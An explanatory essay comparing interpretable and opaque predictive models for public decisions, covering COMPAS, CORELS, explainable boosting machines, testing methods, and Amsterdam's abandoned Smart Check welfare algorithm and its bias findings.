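One example comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records were messy, and some dated from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by examining its models to find and correct faults in the data. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. One team won a prize with an additive model instead, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed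 as well as opaque ones on FICO's data.

Readable models also make mistakes in use easier to avoid. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know this. Typing errors are also more likely in long questionnaires. If 1% of answers are wrong, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of those with three.

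Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would bar the use of an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The stricter rule has no effect until somebody finds the interpretable model, which Rudin acknowledges can take heavy computation and expertise that many organisations lack. The weaker rule at least requires organisations to look for one.

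### Why a simple model may exist

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term *Rashomon effect* for cases where many different models are about equally accurate. This model multiplicity makes it unclear which weights are right, but it also gives an office more models to choose from. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that if very many models are accurate, at least one is likely to be simple.

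Suppose an office can choose among 100,000 models, of which 500, distributed at random, are simple. If 1,000 of the 100,000 are nearly as accurate as the best, the chance that at least one of those 1,000 is simple is over 99%. If only 10 are nearly as accurate, the chance is about 5%.

In practice, simple models are not scattered at random, and Semenova and colleagues call this kind of example artificial. In the earlier case of two coin flips, the outcome occurs when exactly one coin comes up heads. No points table that scores each coin separately can get all four combinations right, but a two-line rule can, so it is worth trying more than one kind of simple model.

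Semenova and colleagues prove that a large set of accurate models must contain simple ones under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are that every accurate model has a simple one close to it, and that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. They concede that most of the conditions are hard to check in practice, and suggest running several standard algorithms before searching for a simple model. If very different algorithms perform about equally well, many good models probably exist, and the search is more likely to succeed.

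Simple models may compare especially well with complicated ones on records about people, because so much of what happens to people depends on chance. Suppose a complicated rule would classify every claimant correctly and a simple one would classify 90% correctly. Then unforeseeable events, such as a new job or an illness, reverse the outcome for a random 30% of claimants. The complicated rule is now right about 70% of them. The simple rule is right about 66%, because some reversals turn its mistakes into correct answers, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4.

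That calculation assumes that the office already knows the complicated rule. Learning the rule from past cases also becomes harder, because a flexible model tends to learn chance patterns in its training records. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) added random errors to the outcomes in four real datasets. As the errors increased, the decision trees that performed best on unseen cases became shallower.

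### Short rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the proportion of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

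Anyone reading the list can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, and a lawyer could object to that rule. A defendant with a COMPAS score cannot tell whether the score relies on anything similar.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear model with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, and that members of the public recruited online did about as well. The model's inputs were age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

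Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with people in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They also fitted their own logistic regression to the five facts participants saw: sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences.

| Who or what predicted re-arrest | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Members of the public, not told whether earlier answers were right | 62% |
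| Members of the public, told after each answer | 64% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Logistic regression with five inputs | 68% |

About 48% of these defendants were arrested again, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 52% of the time. The regression had an advantage over COMPAS because the researchers fitted it to local records.

In other data, additional facts did help. When Lin and colleagues gave their logistic regression ten more facts, about matters such as employment and substance use, it ranked people by risk more accurately. Using the extra information therefore did not require an opaque model.

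These studies show that using a secret model like COMPAS gave courts little or no gain in accuracy. They provide less evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, since complexity is probably not the reason COMPAS is opaque.

### What 160 teams could predict

The Fragile Families Challenge, organised by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, is a better test of complicated models. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes it. The challenge used a long-running American study of children born around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and had to predict them for the others. The outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

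The organisers withheld some of the answers until the end and received valid entries from 160 teams. They scored each entry with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

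The organisers also fitted a regression with four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a closely related measure. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression, and many were less accurate. The teams used a wide range of methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

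The result does not rule out larger gains elsewhere. The teams trained their models on outcomes for only about 2,100 families, while a national benefit office may have hundreds of thousands of past cases. Salganik and colleagues note that administrative records probably differ from their survey data, so an office needs to test models on its own records.

### Explainable boosting machines

Besides short rule lists and regressions, an office that wants a readable model can use an *explainable boosting machine*, which Microsoft Research developed. The model divides each input's values into ranges and learns from data how much each range should contribute, using boosting, the method behind gradient-boosted trees. To score a person, it looks up the contributions and adds them. If it predicts a yes-or-no outcome, it then converts the total to a probability, as a logistic regression does.

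Suppose a model of this type screens applications for benefits, with the following invented contributions.

| Input | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.50 |
| Addresses on file | 3 | +0.45 |
| Savings | €4,000 | +0.20 |
| Earlier benefit claim | Yes | +0.15 |
| Total | | +0.30 |

A total of 0.30 converts to a probability of 0.57. If one address contributed only 0.10, the same applicant with one address would have a total of −0.05 and a probability of 0.49. The table shows exactly how the contributions produce the score, so nobody needs a separate method to estimate them.

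Unlike a logistic regression, the model can represent a sudden jump, such as the earlier one at 12 months of unemployment. But *Compositional Function Networks* points out that additive models may struggle with inputs that act jointly.

The remedy proposed in that 2025 paper is to feed the result of one function into another as well as adding results together. A simpler remedy is to let an explainable boosting machine include selected pairs of inputs, each with its own small table. It could then reproduce the earlier two-tree model exactly, because each of those trees combines only two inputs. Each added pair gives readers another table to check, and 15 inputs form 105 possible pairs.

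*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes these models as about as accurate as the best opaque ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula, tended to do best. This result ranks interpretable methods against each other, not against opaque models, and it may not apply to choosing whom to investigate, which is usually a yes-or-no task.

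*XNNTab* (2025) compares readable and opaque models on seven classification datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On three datasets, XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, beat the better of a logistic regression and a decision tree by less than 0.03. On the other four, its lead ranged from about 0.04 to 0.19. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, closed almost all of the largest gap, though a claimant might not find it readable.

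The opaque models in that comparison were boosted trees, a random forest and an ordinary neural network. They did not include *tabular foundation models*, newer networks trained in advance on many different tables. An office choosing a model now should include one in its own test, since older results cannot show how large its advantage would be.

A comparison can also put the readable model at a disadvantage. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) disables interactions between pairs of inputs in its explainable boosting machines to save computing time, and acknowledges that this may understate their performance.

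### When small gains matter

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested models on two public-policy tasks. One was to find Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that schools could offer tutoring. The other was to find houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. For both tasks, the researchers assumed that staff could handle only a quarter of the cases, and measured *precision*, the proportion of selected cases that were correct.

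| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy over all cases | 89% | 88% |
| Students | Precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | Accuracy over all cases | 89% | 88% |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same for both tasks, but the best opaque model had a clear lead in choosing which houses to inspect. The best readable model for this was a decision tree, even though it had the lowest overall accuracy of the readable models. A rule that bans opaque models when a readable one performs equally well therefore has to specify the measure of performance.

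Even a small advantage in accuracy can matter when the caseload is large. The French benefit fund carried out 166,000 model-led checks in 2024, so two more percentage points of precision would have meant 3,320 more correct selections and 3,320 fewer checks on people whose files were in order.

In a theoretical paper on fairness and interpretability, Agarwal proves that any classifier that is simple in a formal sense can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. This is plausible partly because a short rule treats people alike even when they differ in ways that matter. But proving that a better model exists does not mean an office can find it using limited, noisy records, and the argument for simple models has the same weakness.

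The case for opaque models is strongest for images and text. A single pixel has no useful meaning on its own, so a table assigning points to pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in this area, but describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training images. These are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. For letters and case notes, an office could use a language model to extract facts, have staff check them against the documents, and then use a readable model to weigh them.

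### Whether people understand simple models better

Bell and colleagues also tested whether readable models are easier to understand. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each participant saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP values. Participants had to predict the model's output for a student or house and name the input that mattered most to the model overall.

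The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the readable and opaque models on either task. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing. When they saw a diagram of a decision tree, they often assumed that the input at the top mattered most, even when it didn't.

This is good evidence that publishing a formula does not ensure that officials will understand it. It also fits the earlier experiment, in which people who saw a model's coefficients corrected fewer of its mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of model are equally understandable, because participants did each task only once per model and, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, some misunderstood the question about the most important input. Even participants who saw the random forest without SHAP values received a ranking of its inputs.

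The tasks also did not cover the main advantage of a readable model in a dispute. A claimant who struggles with a points table can take it to an adviser, who can recalculate the score and find any mistake. With a random forest, the adviser would need access to the model to do this.

### Running the comparison

Suppose an office can check 1,000 claimants. If an opaque model selects them, 30% have been overpaid, compared with 28% if a readable model selects them.

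| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 300 | 280 |
| Wrongful referrals | 700 | 720 |

The opaque model produces 20 more correct referrals and 20 fewer wrongful ones. If a correct referral is worth €1,000 to the public and a wrongful one costs the office and the claimant a combined €200, the gain is 20 × €1,000 + 20 × €200 = €24,000.

The office has to weigh this gain, €24 for each of the 1,000 people checked, against the drawbacks of giving poorer reasons. Some of these are fixed costs, such as paying outside experts to test the model, which matter less as the caseload grows. The rest is harm to the people checked, for example when someone cannot tell that a wrong input caused the referral. If the office values that harm at more than €24 per person on average, the readable model is better however large the caseload.

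These calculations leave out legal duties. If the law requires reasons that the office cannot give, greater precision does not excuse the failure. But an office with an opaque model can still offer what-if tests, so it should count as the harm of opacity only what people lose compared with a readable model.

The office also needs to know whether the two-point difference is real. If it checked a separate sample of 1,000 people chosen by each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +6 points, so the opaque model might be worse.

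A more efficient test is to run both models on the same files and check only the people whom one model selects and the other doesn't. Suppose 800 people are on both lists and each model selects another 200. The 800 count equally for both models, so they don't affect the comparison. If 60 of the opaque model's 200 and 40 of the readable model's 200 were overpaid, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 18. The office gets a clearer answer from only 400 checks.

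The office has to carry out these checks because past investigations mostly cover people whom an earlier model or official found suspicious. The files should come from a later period than the training records, since the office will use the model on future claimants. The office should also put similar effort into preparing both models and keep the final test cases out of that work.

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to ask whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the purpose, and to compare complex models with simple ones and with experts in the field. A benefit office could therefore compare its opaque model with a model that uses about four inputs and with its own caseworkers' decisions. If the caseworkers do as well as both models, the office may not need either model.

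### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose a readable model, tested it for bias and compared it with caseworkers, but still abandoned it. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to help choose which welfare applications to investigate, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

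The model was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for them. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An enforcement officer then decided whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second officer investigated, and a third employee decided on the benefit, as the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* explains.

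The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had judged some groups more harshly, the model could reproduce that pattern. The sample was also unusual. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data, found that over 50% of the training cases had the label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

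#### The first results

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model differed by nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
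| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

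Equalising the city's measure across the two groups would not have equalised the other measures. The figures imply that about 40 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53 in every 100 Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 of every 100 applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

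The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern.

#### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants had the "investigation worthy" label. Counting each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 makes both totals 50. Swapping the two weights for the unlabelled cases makes those totals 50 as well. The model is then less likely to give weight to inputs that merely distinguish the two groups.

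The new version wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups in the proportion of flags that were wrong had grown. It also found that a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, had grown.

An advisory council that included benefit recipients had already asked the city to stop using the algorithm, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier comments had led the city to drop age and reduce the number of inputs.

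#### The 2023 pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

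Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because problems were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. In a rough calculation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.27, in data where half the cases have the label. If the true rate among applicants is 7%, and nothing else differs, those odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 50% chance of needing investigation, the city would then have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

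A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias reversed. Chance may account for some of the reversal. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were men, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both groups equally. The new applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test.

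Anyone with the model could read how each of the 15 inputs affected a score, and the journalists used it to score an imaginary applicant. But nobody could tell from the weights whether investigators had labelled past cases fairly, or how often the model would be wrong about new ones. The city learned about those errors by investigating people. An opaque model trained on the same labels would have had the same problem, and individual scores would have been harder to trace.

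In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Its manager had wanted about another year of testing. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, although the entry still includes the claim that the model can identify which applications merit investigation better than staff can. Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate, despite Amsterdam's finding that they wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often.
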